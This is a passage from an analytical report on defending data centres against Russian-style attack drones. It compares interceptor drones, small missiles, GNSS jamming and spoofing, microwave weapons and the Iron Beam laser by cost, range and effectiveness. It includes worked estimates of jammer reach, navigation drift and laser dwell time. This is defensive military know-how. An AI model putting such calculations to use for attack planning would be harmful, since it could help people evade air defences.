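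Each pilot flies one interceptor at a time, so the number of pilots limits how many drones can be engaged at once. If 100 Shaheds arrive together and each interception attempt has a 68% chance of success, 50 pilots would use 150 interceptors, worth about $450,000, and about six drones would still get through. Getting a similar result against 100 jet-powered drones flying at 500 km/h would take about 250 pilots, even if the jets were no harder to hit, because each pilot would have time for only one attempt.

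Keeping fifty pilots on duty at all hours requires employing about 250, and few owners would hire so many to wait for a raid that may never come. Remote control would let many sites share a pool of pilots, as long as an enemy did not attack them all on the same night. Letting one person supervise several automatic interceptors would help more, especially at a single site, because drones crossing a country pass many crews on their way.

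Wreckage would also fall farther from the site than it would with guns. An interceptor that rams a Shahed 10 km away drops it on land the data centre does not own.

### Jet-powered drones and other Russian countermeasures

Russia's most effective answer to interceptors was faster, jet-powered drones. Ukraine recorded 180 of them in 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Tests Four Interceptors to Counter Jet-Powered Geran Drones* (2026). Russia launched about 350 in June 2026, 1,500 in July and 3,500 in September. In *A war of drones*, Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) tracked weekly launches and interceptions and found that the gap between them narrowed in spring as interceptors spread, then started to widen in June. They blame Ukraine's military and political leaders for not anticipating the jet-powered drones.

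The Geran-4 cruises at 350 to 500 km/h, at heights from 100 to 5,000 metres. Its speed reduces its range to 850 km, but that is still enough to cross the Gulf, which is only a few hundred kilometres wide. At full speed, it outruns a Sting or P1-Sun, so the interceptor has to meet it head-on. Their combined speed of about 850 km/h leaves the interceptor's pilot four seconds over the last kilometre. Gun crews' time to react has also fallen, from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026).

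The General Staff now reports jets separately. These rates cover every weapon, including fighter aircraft and missiles.

| Period in 2026 | Jets launched | Jets stopped | Other drones stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | About 3,500 | 55% | No comparable figure |
| October | About 4,000 | 66% | 89% |
| 1–10 November | 1,695 | 83% | 91% |
| 22–28 November | 1,126 | 77% | 91% |

Zoria's *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (2026) gives the September rate, which agrees with the air force's count of 1,935 jet drones destroyed, reported in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026). October's rates come from the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). The number of jets launched that month is an estimate based on the 2,688 destroyed,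 a figure from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). The November figures, in which the other drones include decoys, come from Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Forces neutralize over 3,000 Russian attack UAVs* and UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

Ukraine's defences have clearly improved against jet-powered drones, but those figures are weak evidence of how well interceptor drones work. F-16, Mirage and MiG-29 fighters, which no data centre can buy, play a large part in shooting the jet-powered drones down, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*. Jet-powered drones still make up most of the drones that get through. Vivdych (2026) calculates in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a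 week* that 255 got past the defences in the last week of November, compared with about 70 other drones.

Russia also changes its routes and altitudes, and mixes decoys and missiles into the same raids. Delo.ua reports that on the night of 10 November Russia launched barely half as many drones as the night before but almost the same number of jet-powered ones, which raised their share from a third to nearly 60%. A raid with fewer tracks on a crew's radar may therefore be harder to stop.

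### Faster interceptors

By late August Ukraine had field-tested four interceptors against jet-powered drones, and by October it was testing five. Wild Hornets says its Sting S had destroyed about ten Geran-4s and several Geran-5s by early October, mostly under remote control. SkyFall says its P1-SUN JetKiller destroyed a Geran-5 (Interfax-Ukraine, *SkyFall's P1-SUN JetKiller interceptor destroys Russian Geran-5 jet-powered drone*). Udinmwen gives the JetKiller's speed as 220 mph (354 km/h), well below the Geran-5's maximum of 600 km/h. The interceptor must therefore have met its target from ahead or from the side, unless the target was flying unusually slowly. General Cherry has helped to fit an afterburner to the Bullet. Ukraine's forces have also accepted a jet-powered interceptor, Alexa Spatium, into service.

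These numbers are small compared with thousands of jet-powered drones a month. Zelensky said in September that another new model had hit its target but its control needed more work, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine has 'successfully tested' new interceptor against Russian jet-powered drones, Zelensky says*. Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of parliament's defence committee, thinks engineers can match the jets' speed but will struggle to produce such interceptors cheaply in large numbers (NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026)). Wild Hornets expects this work to go faster than its work against ordinary Shaheds, which took about a year, because the crews and infrastructure already exist.

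A single site would gain more from better radar than from faster interceptors alone. In the example above, doubling the interceptor's speed to 600 km/h moves the first attempt against a 500 km/h jet from 4.4 km to 6.4 km out. It also allows a second attempt, but only 1.2 km from the launch point, which is inside the fence of a large campus. Keeping the 300 km/h interceptor but detecting the jet at 40 km instead of 20 km allows attempts at 11.9 km and 2.9 km. The radar would have to detect a small, low-flying target at 40 km, and the pilot would have to hit it head-on.

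A Ukrainian lawmaker expects Russia's newest jet drone to reach 1,000 km/h and says that countering the fastest drones requires missiles as well as interceptors (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h*).

### Cheap missiles and guided rockets

A small missile costs several times as much as a Sting but flies much faster. One that averaged 500 metres a second would cover 5 km in ten seconds, while a jet at 500 km/h would fly 1.4 km. A missile crew could fire, check the result and fire again in the time a drone pilot has for one attempt.

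Hvozdiar puts the price of a small interceptor missile at $20,000 to $30,000. Delo.ua reports that Brave1 has set a limit of $20,000 each for two Ukrainian designs still in development. The American APKWS, a kit that adds laser guidance to an unguided 70 mm rocket, is in the same class, with a commonly quoted price of $25,000 to $40,000 a round. However, someone has to keep a laser pointed at the drone until the rocket arrives. The AIM-120, which fighters and ground-based NASAMS launchers fire, costs about $1.03 million.

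The small missile's value for money depends on how often it hits. The table uses Delo.ua's assumption of $4,000 per kill for detection, duty and upkeep.

| Weapon | Price per shot | Shots per kill | Cost per kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-powered interceptor drone | $10,000 | 2 | $24,000 |
| Jet-powered interceptor drone | $10,000 | 3 | $34,000 |
| Small missile | $20,000 | 1 | $24,000 |
| Small missile | $20,000 | 2 | $44,000 |
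| AIM-120 | $1.03 million | 1 | $1.03 million |

The $10,000 is the upper limit an investor gave Reuters for one jet-powered interceptor, the Griffen. If a small missile costs twice as much as an interceptor but hits twice as often, the two cost the same per kill. The missile may then be the better buy for a campus, because it takes less time and needs fewer pilots. Even its worst case here, $44,000, is well below the roughly $115,000 cost of a Geran-5. But none of these success rates is measured, and the cheapest Ukrainian missiles were still in development in October.

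Ukraine still uses expensive weapons against drones, which shows that the choice of weapon remains unsettled. Shooting down a jet drone costs between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon, according to a charity that raises money for interceptors (Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*).

### Exports

Foreign interest in Ukraine's interceptors rose sharply after Iran's attacks on the Gulf. Hrytseniuk told Altman in May that interest had gone from almost zero to the "number one topic" in his talks with allies, and that Ukraine could produce far more than 2,000 a day if it had export contracts. TWZ had earlier reported that Ukrainian law prohibited such exports, and Hrytseniuk said he did not know whether that had changed. In March, President Trump said that the United States did not need Ukraine's help with drone defence.

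The American interceptor Merops reached the Gulf war first. The United States had sent it to Ukraine in 2024, and during the war with Iran sent it to the Middle East to protect American forces. Hrytseniuk attributes much of its performance to advice from Ukrainian soldiers. Siegel reports that the US Army has also spent $5.2 million on another interceptor, the Bumblebee V2. The army bought it to ram small drones, so it is a doubtful choice against a 200 kg Shahed.

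Hrytseniuk thinks the United States and its allies need at least ten types of interceptor, including models for decoys, high-flying targets, jets and long patrols. A campus that guards only its own surroundings needs fewer, and it can leave the long patrols to the state. It would still have to buy supporting equipment. Hrytseniuk told Altman that "interceptors themselves do nothing" without radars, navigation and control systems, and links that let pilots work from shelters.

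## Jamming, spoofing and microwave weapons

Electronic warfare uses radio signals to disrupt a drone's navigation or control link so that the drone misses its target. Unlike a gun or an interceptor, it does not have to hit the drone. It needs no ammunition, and one transmitter can affect every drone within range, so a larger raid costs no more to jam. Microwave weapons use far more radio energy to damage the drone's electronics directly. Data centres have plenty of electricity for both, but because they never move, they are harder to protect by jamming than Ukraine's results suggest.

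### How a drone finds its way

A Shahed steers towards its target by satellite navigation. When it loses the signal, it holds its last height with a barometer and its last heading with a compass, according to Militarnyi's *How Shahed Locks Onto Targets*. If the signal returns even for a moment, the drone recalculates its course. Nobody can jam either instrument from the ground, but without satellites the drone's errors build up as it flies. Even weapons that can navigate by sight default to satellite navigation when they have a signal, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem*.

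A jammed drone loses its position and carries on roughly as before, while a spoofed drone steers by a false position, according to Terzi and Khomovska's study for the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research centre. If the false position is 3 km east of the real one, the autopilot turns west to correct the apparent error and the drone passes 3 km west of its target.

### Why a faint signal is easy to drown

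A navigation satellite transmits from about 20,200 km up, and a receiver on the ground picks up roughly a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt. Radio power spreads out as it travels, so doubling the distance cuts it to a quarter. The satellite's antenna concentrates its power on the earth, which makes the signal about as strong as 500 watts sent equally in all directions. For a jammer that transmits P watts in all directions from d kilometres away,

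**noise ÷ satellite signal = (P ÷ 500) × (20,200 ÷ d)²**

At a receiver 10 km away, a one-watt jammer's signal is about 8,000 times stronger than the satellite's. At 40 km it is about 500 times stronger. An ordinary receiver can pick a satellite's known pattern out of noise up to roughly 1,000 times as strong, so the jammer would work at distances up to about 29 km if nothing blocked its path.

Jam-resistant antennas like those on newer Gerans greatly shrink that distance. Militarnyi's example antenna suppresses several jammers at once by 50 decibels (a factor of 100,000) or a single jammer by 80 decibels (a factor of 100 million). Its example of a powerful jammer is a 100-watt transmitter with a directional antenna. If the jammer's antenna concentrates the power 100-fold, the formula gives these results.

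| Drone's antenna | Jammers in range | Reach of each jammer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One | To the horizon, about 54 km for a drone 100 m up |
| Jam-resistant | Several, in different directions | About 9 km |
| Jam-resistant | One | About 300 m |

Several jammers in different directions therefore work much better than a single strong one. Militarnyi describes two ways to arrange them. A wide network jams the drone for most of its flight, but each antenna element added to the drone requires more stations, and elements are easier to add than stations. Powerful jammers around one important site are quicker to set up, but they are less effective when many drones come from all sides.

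### Pokrova and Lima

Ukraine has tried a spoofing network on a national scale. Its Pokrova system sends false satellite navigation signals over large areas, so that drones keep flying but on false coordinates. Terzi and Khomovska report that during an attack on 5 September 2024, some drones lost their bearings, while others turned back towards Russia or flew towards Belarus.

Lima, made by the Ukrainian start-up Cascade Systems, jams and spoofs. Ukraine began deploying it in July 2024 and has since received more than 400 stations, according to Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Bets on Low-Cost EW 'Lima' to Spoof Russian Drones*. Cascade charges up to $68,000 a station and says a major city needs 30 to 100, or about $2 million to $6.8 million at that price. The larger sum is less than a tenth of the price of one Skynex battery.

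Lima's early success did not last. One of its developers, an officer known as Alchemist, told Trench Art that electronic warfare had given cities "nearly complete protection for months". Most jammers then had four or eight channels, and Russia moved to antennas with 12 or more. Yurii Ihnat, an air force spokesman, said that suppressing a Shahed now took more stations but that the method still worked (Ukrinform's *Russia upgrades Shahed drones with new tech, EW protection*). According to the Kyiv Independent, jamming used to succeed if there were more stations than antenna elements, until Chinese developers sold Russia mathematical models that let its antennas resist jamming even then.

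Cascade responded with an upgrade. Alchemist says the upgrade stops the antenna from locating the source of the false signals, so 32 stations are enough to cut a Kinzhal, a Russian hypersonic missile, off from its satellites. He says 58 of 59 Kinzhals missed after Ukraine set up its network. Maksym Skoretskyi, who heads electronic warfare for Ukraine's land forces, confirmed that figure and said nobody had previously suppressed antennas with 16 or 32 channels. His word counts for more than Cascade's because he uses the system and Cascade makes it, but neither has published the data.

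The claims about drones are harder to accept. Cascade told Kyiv Post that Lima had jammed more than 20,500 Shaheds in 18 months. If so, 400 stations at $68,000 each cost about $1,300 per drone, before staff, electricity and upgrades, or about a third of the cost of a kill with Sting. But Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian electronic warfare system Lima has downed 26 Kinzhal missiles* (2026) reports the company as saying that it diverted more than 10,000 drones in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Russia launched about 36,400 in the first half of the year, according to *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026*, an average of 18,200 a quarter, so Lima would have diverted more than half of them. Cascade may be counting decoys, and gun and interceptor crews may have shot down and counted some of the same drones.

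### Drones that Ukraine recorded as lost

Official figures offer a partial check. For some time the Ukrainian air force reported how many drones were "lost", meaning they disappeared from tracking without anyone shooting them down or recording a hit. Analysts have often attributed these losses to electronic warfare. The 2024 figures below come from Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*. The 2025 figures come from the Institute for Science and International Security's *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025), Euromaidan Press' *Why Russian Shahed explosive drones increasingly evade Ukrainian air defenses* and Janes.

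| Period | Drones launched | Recorded as lost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2024 | 105 | 23 | 22% |
| 1–2 December 2024 | 110 | 50 | 45% |
| 1 March to 12 May 2025 | 7,974 | 2,785 | 35% |
| 6–7 May 2025 | 187 | 64 | 34% |
| 16–17 June 2025 | 440 | 166 | 38% |

All but one of these rows cover a single night each, so the doubling in late 2024 may partly be chance. The June figure may also include a few missiles. Even so, the figures show no collapse in the share lost in the first half of 2025, when Russia was fitting better antennas.

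The share of Russia's Shahed-type drones that hit something rose from about 3% of launches in January 2025 to 16% in April and 19% in October, and ended the year at 17%, according to Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. Anokhin lists 16-element antennas among the causes, along with cameras and modems, more attacks on places near the front or the border, and the large number of drones, but his figures cannot show how much each contributed.

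Decoys also inflate the number of drones recorded as lost. All 64 drones that the air force recorded as lost on the night of 6–7 May were decoys, according to Euromaidan Press. A decoy that runs out of fuel over a field disappears from radar much as a jammed Shahed does. Decoys made up about 40% of launches in the last quarter of 2025. All the drones recorded as lost that spring could have been decoys, though that is unlikely. The figure can also understate the effect of jamming. When a jammer turns a Shahed away from its target and a gun later destroys it, the kill is attributed to the gun.

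The same calculation is no longer possible, because the bulletins now give a single total for drones shot down or suppressed. Donald Hill found that the share of drones hitting their targets mostly fell in early 2026, in an analysis published by the Ukrainian site iPress. He credits Lima, along with better-trained crews, more equipment and closer coordination. His data end in April, before the jet-powered drones arrived in large numbers.

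### A target that never moves

A data centre doesn't move, so a drone's crew can load its coordinates before launch, and the drone needs satellite navigation only to correct its drift. If the jammers cover only the last few kilometres, the drone will drift little after it loses the signal. A drone sent after a ship or convoy, by contrast, needs updates on the target's position, which come from its own sensors or over a radio link that jamming can cut.

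Even small errors can make a drone miss. Kyiv Post reports that a weapon flying without satellite navigation may drift by about 2,000 metres for every 100 km, which is 20 metres per kilometre if the drift grows evenly. If the drone is equally likely to come down anywhere in a circle around its aim point, with the drift as the radius, its chance of hitting a building is roughly the building's area divided by the circle's. The results below are for a data hall of 200 by 100 metres, using the jammers' reaches calculated above and adding a regional network.

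| Jamming | Distance flown without satellites | Drift | Chance of hitting the hall | Hits from 100 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong jammer at the site, jam-resistant drone | 0.3 km | 6 m | Near certain | About 100 |
| Several strong jammers at the site, jam-resistant drone | 9 km | 180 m | 20% | 20 |
| Jammer at the site, ordinary drone | 54 km | 1.1 km | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| Regional network that defeats the drone's antenna | 100 km | 2 km | 0.2% | 0.2 |

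A single jammer on a data centre's roof is nearly useless against a modern Geran, while a regional network could make almost every drone miss. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the state, which can place stations along the whole route, while a site owner can only jam the end of it. Wind pushes all the drones in a raid the same way, so they may miss together or hit together.

The table describes a lone building, but a large campus is a much easier target for a drone that has drifted. If buildings cover a quarter of a site 5 km across, a drone aimed at the middle that drifts 2 km still lands inside the fence, with about a one-in-four chance of hitting a building. A hundred such drones would hit about 25 buildings or parts of buildings. They would be less likely to hit the most important equipment, which helps, but a defence that lets 25 warheads through has failed. Near misses can also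 do damage, as happened at Amazon's Bahrain site, which was damaged by a drone that did not hit it.

Spoofing could protect a campus better because it can move a drone much farther off course than drift does. Alchemist told Kyiv Post that Lima shifts coordinates by several kilometres, which is enough to make a drone miss even a site that large. The drone needs time to change course, though. A Shahed that receives false coordinates 9 km from the site has three minutes to do so, and a jet-powered drone flying at 500 km/h has about one.

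Neither method works on a drone that is guided by camera. An operator watching live video can correct a drift of 180 metres in the last kilometre, and a drone that matches the ground against stored images relies less on satellites. The defender can try to jam the operator's link, but it uses different frequencies from satellite navigation, and if it runs over the mobile phone network, jamming it also cuts off everyone nearby. Russian authorities have repeatedly shut down mobile internet during drone alerts. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable have no radio link to jam, but the Institute for the Study of War reports cables of only 20 to 40 km, which is too short to reach most data centres.

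The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026), an American campaign group, concludes that jam-resistant versions of the Shahed are pushing defenders back towards expensive weapons that physically destroy drones, and it is probably right about the trend. A set of 32 Lima stations for a campus would still cost only about $2.2 million, less than the interest on a Skynex battery, and would stop some drones before the guns had to deal with them. Buying fewer guns or interceptors as a result would be a mistake, since one new type of drone antenna could make all 32 stations ineffective on the same night.

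### Neighbours, aircraft and clocks

A drone sent off course still carries its warhead, and Skoretskyi told Kyiv Post that an intact drone does more damage where it falls than the debris of one destroyed in the air. This hardly matters in open country, but the owner of a campus on the edge of a city would be sending live warheads into its neighbours' streets. Diverted drones can also cross borders. Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2024) reports that 38 Shaheds entered Belarus on the night of 24–25 November 2024.

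Satellite receivers in phones, cars and aircraft use the same signals as the drones. Terzi and Khomovska report that phones in Ukraine sometimes show the wrong location during alerts. Aircraft have other ways to navigate, but some airports depend on satellites for landing. In 2024 Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month after interference stopped two of its aircraft from landing. A campus near an airport could hardly leave a jammer running, and many countries forbid private owners to use one in peacetime.

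Jamming satellite signals may also disrupt the data centre itself. Many sites take their time from satellite receivers on the roof, because databases spread over several buildings need closely matched clocks to put transactions in the right order. The owner's jammer would be far closer to those receivers than to any drone. If it transmits equally in both directions, a receiver 200 metres away gets 625 times as much noise as a drone 5 km away.

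Spoofing is worse than losing the satellite signal, because the clock may accept a false time without raising an alarm. If the signal is lost, the site's clocks can run unaided for hours or days before they drift far enough to matter. The owner can install atomic clocks or bring in time over fibre from a distant reference, either of which is cheap by the standards of air defence. Some large cloud operators already keep atomic clocks alongside their satellite receivers.

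Jamming is harder to combine with interceptor drones. Interceptor crews told Terzi and Khomovska that electronic warfare can break the links to their drones, and then they have to launch again. A site that used both jammers and interceptors would have to keep the jammers off the interceptors' frequencies, or switch them off while the interceptors were flying.

### How a microwave weapon works

The burst from a high-power microwave weapon enters a drone through its antennas, or through gaps in its casing and along its wiring, which acts as an aerial. It induces voltages higher than the circuits are designed for. A weak burst makes the flight computer restart or give wrong commands, and a stronger one burns out components.

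A microwave weapon could in principle stop drones that jamming cannot, including those that navigate without satellites, because a camera, a compass and an image-matching computer all need working circuits. Epirus (2026), a Californian company, claims that its Leonidas weapon can do this, including against drones that steer by fibre-optic cable or artificial intelligence. The principle is sound, but how strong a burst a particular drone can withstand depends on its wiring and shielding.

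A microwave weapon can hit many drones with one burst because its beam is wide. A beam 10 degrees across is 175 metres wide at 1 km. A laser, such as Israel's Iron Beam, has to hold a narrow spot on one drone at a time. But the microwave beam weakens as it spreads, so a drone at 2 km receives a quarter of the energy it would at 1 km.

Epirus says Leonidas uses solid-state electronics and long pulses. An array of small amplifiers produces the beam. The operator can point the beam without moving the antenna, and switch targets almost instantly, by adjusting the amplifiers' relative timing. The operator can also use software to mark zones that the beam should avoid.

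### The test of 49 drones

The best-known test of Leonidas took place at Camp Atterbury, a military base in Indiana, on 26 August 2025. Epirus (2025) reported that the weapon disabled all 61 drones that flew against it in five scenarios, including 49 with a single pulse. Overt Defense's *Epirus Leonidas System Disables 49-Drone Swarm in Successful Test* (2025) gives the date as 28 August, but Axios' *Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds* (2025), published on the 28th, says the test happened on Tuesday, the 26th. Axios had the only reporter at the test, which observers from several American military services and foreign countries also attended.

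The figure of 49 is therefore sound. New Atlas describes some of the other scenarios. Two groups of three drones approached without warning from opposite directions, an audience member chose which of two drones to disable first, and the operators dropped another drone into a particular safe area. These scenarios test abilities that matter in a real defence, especially disabling one drone while leaving its neighbour flying.

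But Epirus designed the event and invited the audience, and Overt Defense reports that the 49 drones were small quadcopters similar to commercial models. They flew close enough together to fit in one beam. Drones that came from different directions, or flew half a kilometre apart, would each need a separate burst, though Leonidas could still disable them quickly by steering its beam from one to the next.

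### Price, range and deployment

The US Army received its first Leonidas prototype in 2023 (Judson, 2023, *Army gets first high-power microwave prototype to counter drone swarms*). In July 2025 it agreed to pay $43.5 million for two second-generation units for fixed sites, or about $21.8 million each. This is the closest figure to a public unit price, but the contract may also have covered testing and support.

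The army has since restructured the deal into an $18 million contract for mobile versions, according to the Vanguard USA's *Epirus*. Epirus's chief executive, Andy Lowery, said that the responsible general did not think fixed or semi-fixed directed energy made sense for the future force. That is a reasonable objection for an army that moves, but it does not apply to a data centre. The army's decision does affect supply, because the owner of a campus might now be asking for a model that the manufacturer's main customer no longer wants.

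Leonidas is still mostly in trials. The Pentagon has selected it as one of the first four directed-energy weapons that a pilot programme will field and test at American bases (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*). The Marine Corps has ordered a version for $11 million and expects it in the second quarter of 2027 (Defense Daily, *Epirus Tightens Relationship With Marines To Counter Drones Using Directed Energy*). Epirus and two partners have also put Leonidas on a self-driving pickup truck to protect sites in the United States from small drones (Defense Daily, *Epirus, GD And Kodiak Unveil Autonomous Directed Energy System*).

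There is no well-established public figure for its range, but Lowery said that the Medium version has about a third of the power and range of the large one. The range probably falls as much as the power because a smaller antenna also focuses the beam less well. If both the power and the antenna's area fall to a third, so does the distance at which a drone receives a given dose.

If each weapon had a range of 2 km, a square campus 5 km on a side would need about eight, spaced 2.5 km apart along the fence, at a total cost of $174 million. Halfway between two weapons, the beams would reach about 1.6 km beyond the fence. A Shahed would cross that distance in 31 seconds, and a jet at 500 km/h would cross it in 11. The electricity for each burst would cost almost nothing, and the weapons would need no ammunition.

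### Large attack drones

Leonidas does not seem to have been used against a Shahed-sized drone in any public test. A larger drone has longer wiring to pick up the microwave energy, which would help the defender. But it can also carry metal shielding that would be too heavy for a quadcopter, and a piston engine can keep running without a computer.

What a drone does after it is hit matters more at a data centre. A quadcopter whose rotors stop drops almost straight down. A Shahed has wings and may glide on, or keep flying under power with its controls stuck. Even if it fell from 300 metres without gliding, it would travel about 390 metres forward before it hit the ground, and a jet-powered drone at 500 km/h would travel about 1.1 km. A weapon with a range of 2 km would have to disable the jet-powered drone within a few seconds of it coming into range to keep the wreck outside the fence. A drone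 already diving at the site might still hit it after a successful burst.

Lowery describes lasers as a spear and Leonidas as a shield behind them, to stop swarms that get past the lasers. That role suits defence against quadcopters. But 1 or 2 km is too close for a last line of defence against a 200 kg drone with a live warhead, unless the weapon breaks up the airframe, which microwaves do not do.

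### What the beam could do to the site

A microwave weapon could damage the electronics of the data centre it defends. The halls are probably the safest part, since metal walls and server cabinets block much of the energy, although doors, vents and cable entries let some in. Equipment outside is more exposed, including cooling controllers, protective relays in the switchgear, cameras, fire sensors, radio links, and the site's own radar and interceptors. Under common international standards, computing equipment is tested against radio fields of only about 3 volts per metre and industrial equipment against about 10, while a weapon probably needs hundreds to disable a drone.

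A microwave weapon could expose the site's own equipment to as much power as the drone, because the equipment is much closer to the antenna. If a thousandth of the beam's strength leaked out sideways, a cooling controller 50 metres from the antenna would receive about 1.6 times as much power as a drone 2 km away in the middle of the beam. Epirus calls its weapon "low-collateral" and points to its safe zones, but nobody independent seems to have published measurements of its effect on nearby equipment.

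An owner could reduce the risk by putting the weapons on the fence, facing outwards, and screening the equipment behind them. But the weapons could then not fire across the campus at a drone that had already got in. Test-firing the weapon near a sample of the site's own cooling controllers before buying it would also make sense, because the beam could shut down the cooling during a raid.

Lockheed Martin's MORFIUS prototype instead carries its microwave weapon on a drone. The emitter gets close to its target, so it needs less power, and it fires far from the owner's own electronics. The company is increasing production of prototypes and preparing more flight tests, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Airborne microwave counter-drone system enters prototype production*.

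## Iron Beam

Iron Beam is an Israeli weapon that holds a 100-kilowatt laser beam on one spot of a drone until part of the drone fails. Rafael, the state-owned arms maker that developed it with Elbit Systems, gives its range as about 10 km. It needs no ammunition, and each shot is supposed to cost a few dollars. The Israeli military received its first Iron Beam in December 2025, two months before the war with Iran, and hardly used it in that war.

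### From radar to burn-through

An Iron Beam battery consists of a radar, a command unit and two lasers, according to Army Technology. The radar detects the drone, a thermal camera takes over tracking, and both lasers can then fire at the same target.

Each laser combines the light of many smaller fibre lasers, which use electricity to produce light inside long glass fibres. Globes' *Rafael unveils three versions of Iron Beam laser system* puts the number of beams at 100 to 200. The beam director, a telescope on a swivelling mount, sends the light out and keeps it pointed at the drone.

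Air distorts the laser beam on its way to the drone. The sun heats the air unevenly, creating eddies that act as lenses and push the beam off course, widen it and make it flicker, as *Powering the Space Elevator* (2026) explains. Adaptive optics alter the outgoing light to cancel this distortion. Rafael's version, described by Defense Update, splits the laser into hundreds of probe beams with slightly different settings. Some reach the drone with little distortion and reflect back. The system measures the reflections, applies the settings that worked to all the beams, and keeps adjusting as the air changes.

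The beams then arrive in step, so their waves reinforce each other. A hundred equal beams in step focus most of their light on about a hundredth of the area they would cover out of step.

The laser heats the drone rather than blowing it apart as a missile would. Retired Major General Rajan Kochhar, quoted in Business Standard's *A laser dome*, says the heat builds up until the airframe, motor, fuel system or a control surface fails. Army Recognition adds that the heat can also ignite the fuel or disable the warhead's fuze. This takes seconds, and the beam has to stay on the same spot while the drone moves.

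### How wide the spot is

Even a perfect beam spreads as it travels, because light spreads whenever it passes through an opening. The width of the spot on the target is

**spot width = 2.44 × wavelength × range ÷ aperture**

Iron Beam's laser leaves through an opening, or aperture, 450 mm wide. At the wavelength of a typical industrial fibre laser, about 1.08 thousandths of a millimetre, the spot is at least 29 mm wide at 5 km and 59 mm wide at 10 km. The 5 km figure fits Army Technology's description of an area roughly the size of a coin. *Pulsed Laser Interactions with Space Debris* (2013) uses a similar formula with a constant about half as large, because it measures only the bright middle of the spot.

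Iron Beam's earlier beam director had an aperture of 250 mm. Widening it to 450 mm shrank the laser's spot on the target to less than a third of its former area, which increased the heating there as much as tripling the laser's power would have.

Without adaptive optics, turbulence would undo most of that. Weinberg and Kracman (2021), in *Armoured Fighting Vehicle Team Performance Prediction against Missile Attacks*, give a formula for the widest aperture that still helps in turbulent air. With their sample turbulence value, that aperture is about 8 cm at 5 km. An uncorrected beam from a 450 mm telescope would make a spot about six times as wide as the ideal, with 34 times the area.

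No published figure shows how well Rafael's correction works. The calculations below assume that it keeps the spot to twice its ideal width, which is 59 mm at 5 km.

### Dwell time in clear air and in haze

Dwell time is the number of seconds the laser must stay on one spot to disable the drone. It is the energy needed divided by the power that gets through the air:

**dwell time = (energy needed per cm² × spot area) ÷ (laser power × share of light that gets through)**

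The energy needed depends on what the drone is made of. In *Experimental Investigation on Ablation Behaviors of CFRP Laminates in an Atmospheric Environment*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2022) aimed a 750-watt fibre laser at a 6 mm spot on a carbon-fibre plate 2 mm thick. After 20 seconds the crater was more than 2 mm deep, partly because the plate had swollen. The beam had by then delivered 53 kilojoules per square centimetre. This is probably close to the most energy needed for a skin of that thickness, because heat had 20 seconds to leak away under such a weak beam, and a wing under load could break before the beam got through. The plate reflected only 9% of the light, so carbon fibre itself gives a drone little protection.

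Aluminium needs far less energy. By the heating formula that Weinberg and Kracman use, a 2 mm sheet that reflects 30% of the light reaches its melting point after about 0.4 kilojoules per square centimetre. They also cite a Rheinmetall test in which a 30-kilowatt laser stopped five mortar shells 1 km away in about four seconds. That is at most 24 kilojoules per shell, or about 8 per square centimetre if the spot was 2 cm wide. For a drone, 10 kilojoules per square centimetre seems a reasonable estimate.

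At 5 km the spot covers 27 square centimetres, so the laser has to deliver 270 kilojoules. Weinberg and Kracman's sample figure for clear air implies that each kilometre removes 11.5% of the remaining light, which leaves 54 of the laser's 100 kilowatts and makes the dwell time five seconds. If the laser takes another two seconds to turn to the next drone and settle on it, it can destroy about nine drones a minute at that distance.

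If each kilometre of haze removes 39% of the remaining light, only 8 kilowatts are left after 5 km. The dwell time then rises to 33 seconds, and the laser destroys fewer than two drones a minute. The table gives the results for other distances.

| Distance | Spot width | Dwell time, clear air | Drones per minute, clear air | Dwell time, haze | Drones per minute, haze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 23 mm | 0.6 s | 24 | 1.2 s | 19 |
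| 3 km | 35 mm | 1.4 s | 18 | 4.4 s | 9 |
| 5 km | 59 mm | 5 s | 9 | 33 s | 1.7 |
| 10 km | 117 mm | 37 s | 1.6 | 27 min | 0 |

At Rafael's stated range of 10 km, the laser needs more than half a minute per drone even in clear air. It might still be used at that range against a single drone, but against a raid its useful range is 5 km or less. Fog weakens the beam far more than haze does. In fog that halves the beam's power every 50 metres, about a millionth of the light remains after 1 km, so the 100-kilowatt laser delivers about a tenth of a watt.

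Rafael's smaller Iron Beam M has 50 kilowatts of power and a 250 mm aperture. By the same calculation, it heats a target 5.3 km away as intensely as the full-sized laser heats one at 10 km. This is consistent with a Globes report that its range is about half that of the full-sized version.

### How many drones one laser can stop

The drones get closer while the laser is firing, so each one takes less time to destroy than the last. The next table shows how many drones one laser could stop if they all flew straight at it together. It assumes that the laser starts firing when the drones are 5 km away and must finish by the time they are 1 km away.

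| Assumptions | Drones at 180 km/h | Drones at 500 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 24 | 9 |
| Haze | 16 | 6 |
| Clear air, drones that need 53 kilojoules per cm² | 11 | 4 |
| Clear air, eight seconds to switch targets instead of two | 9 | 3 |

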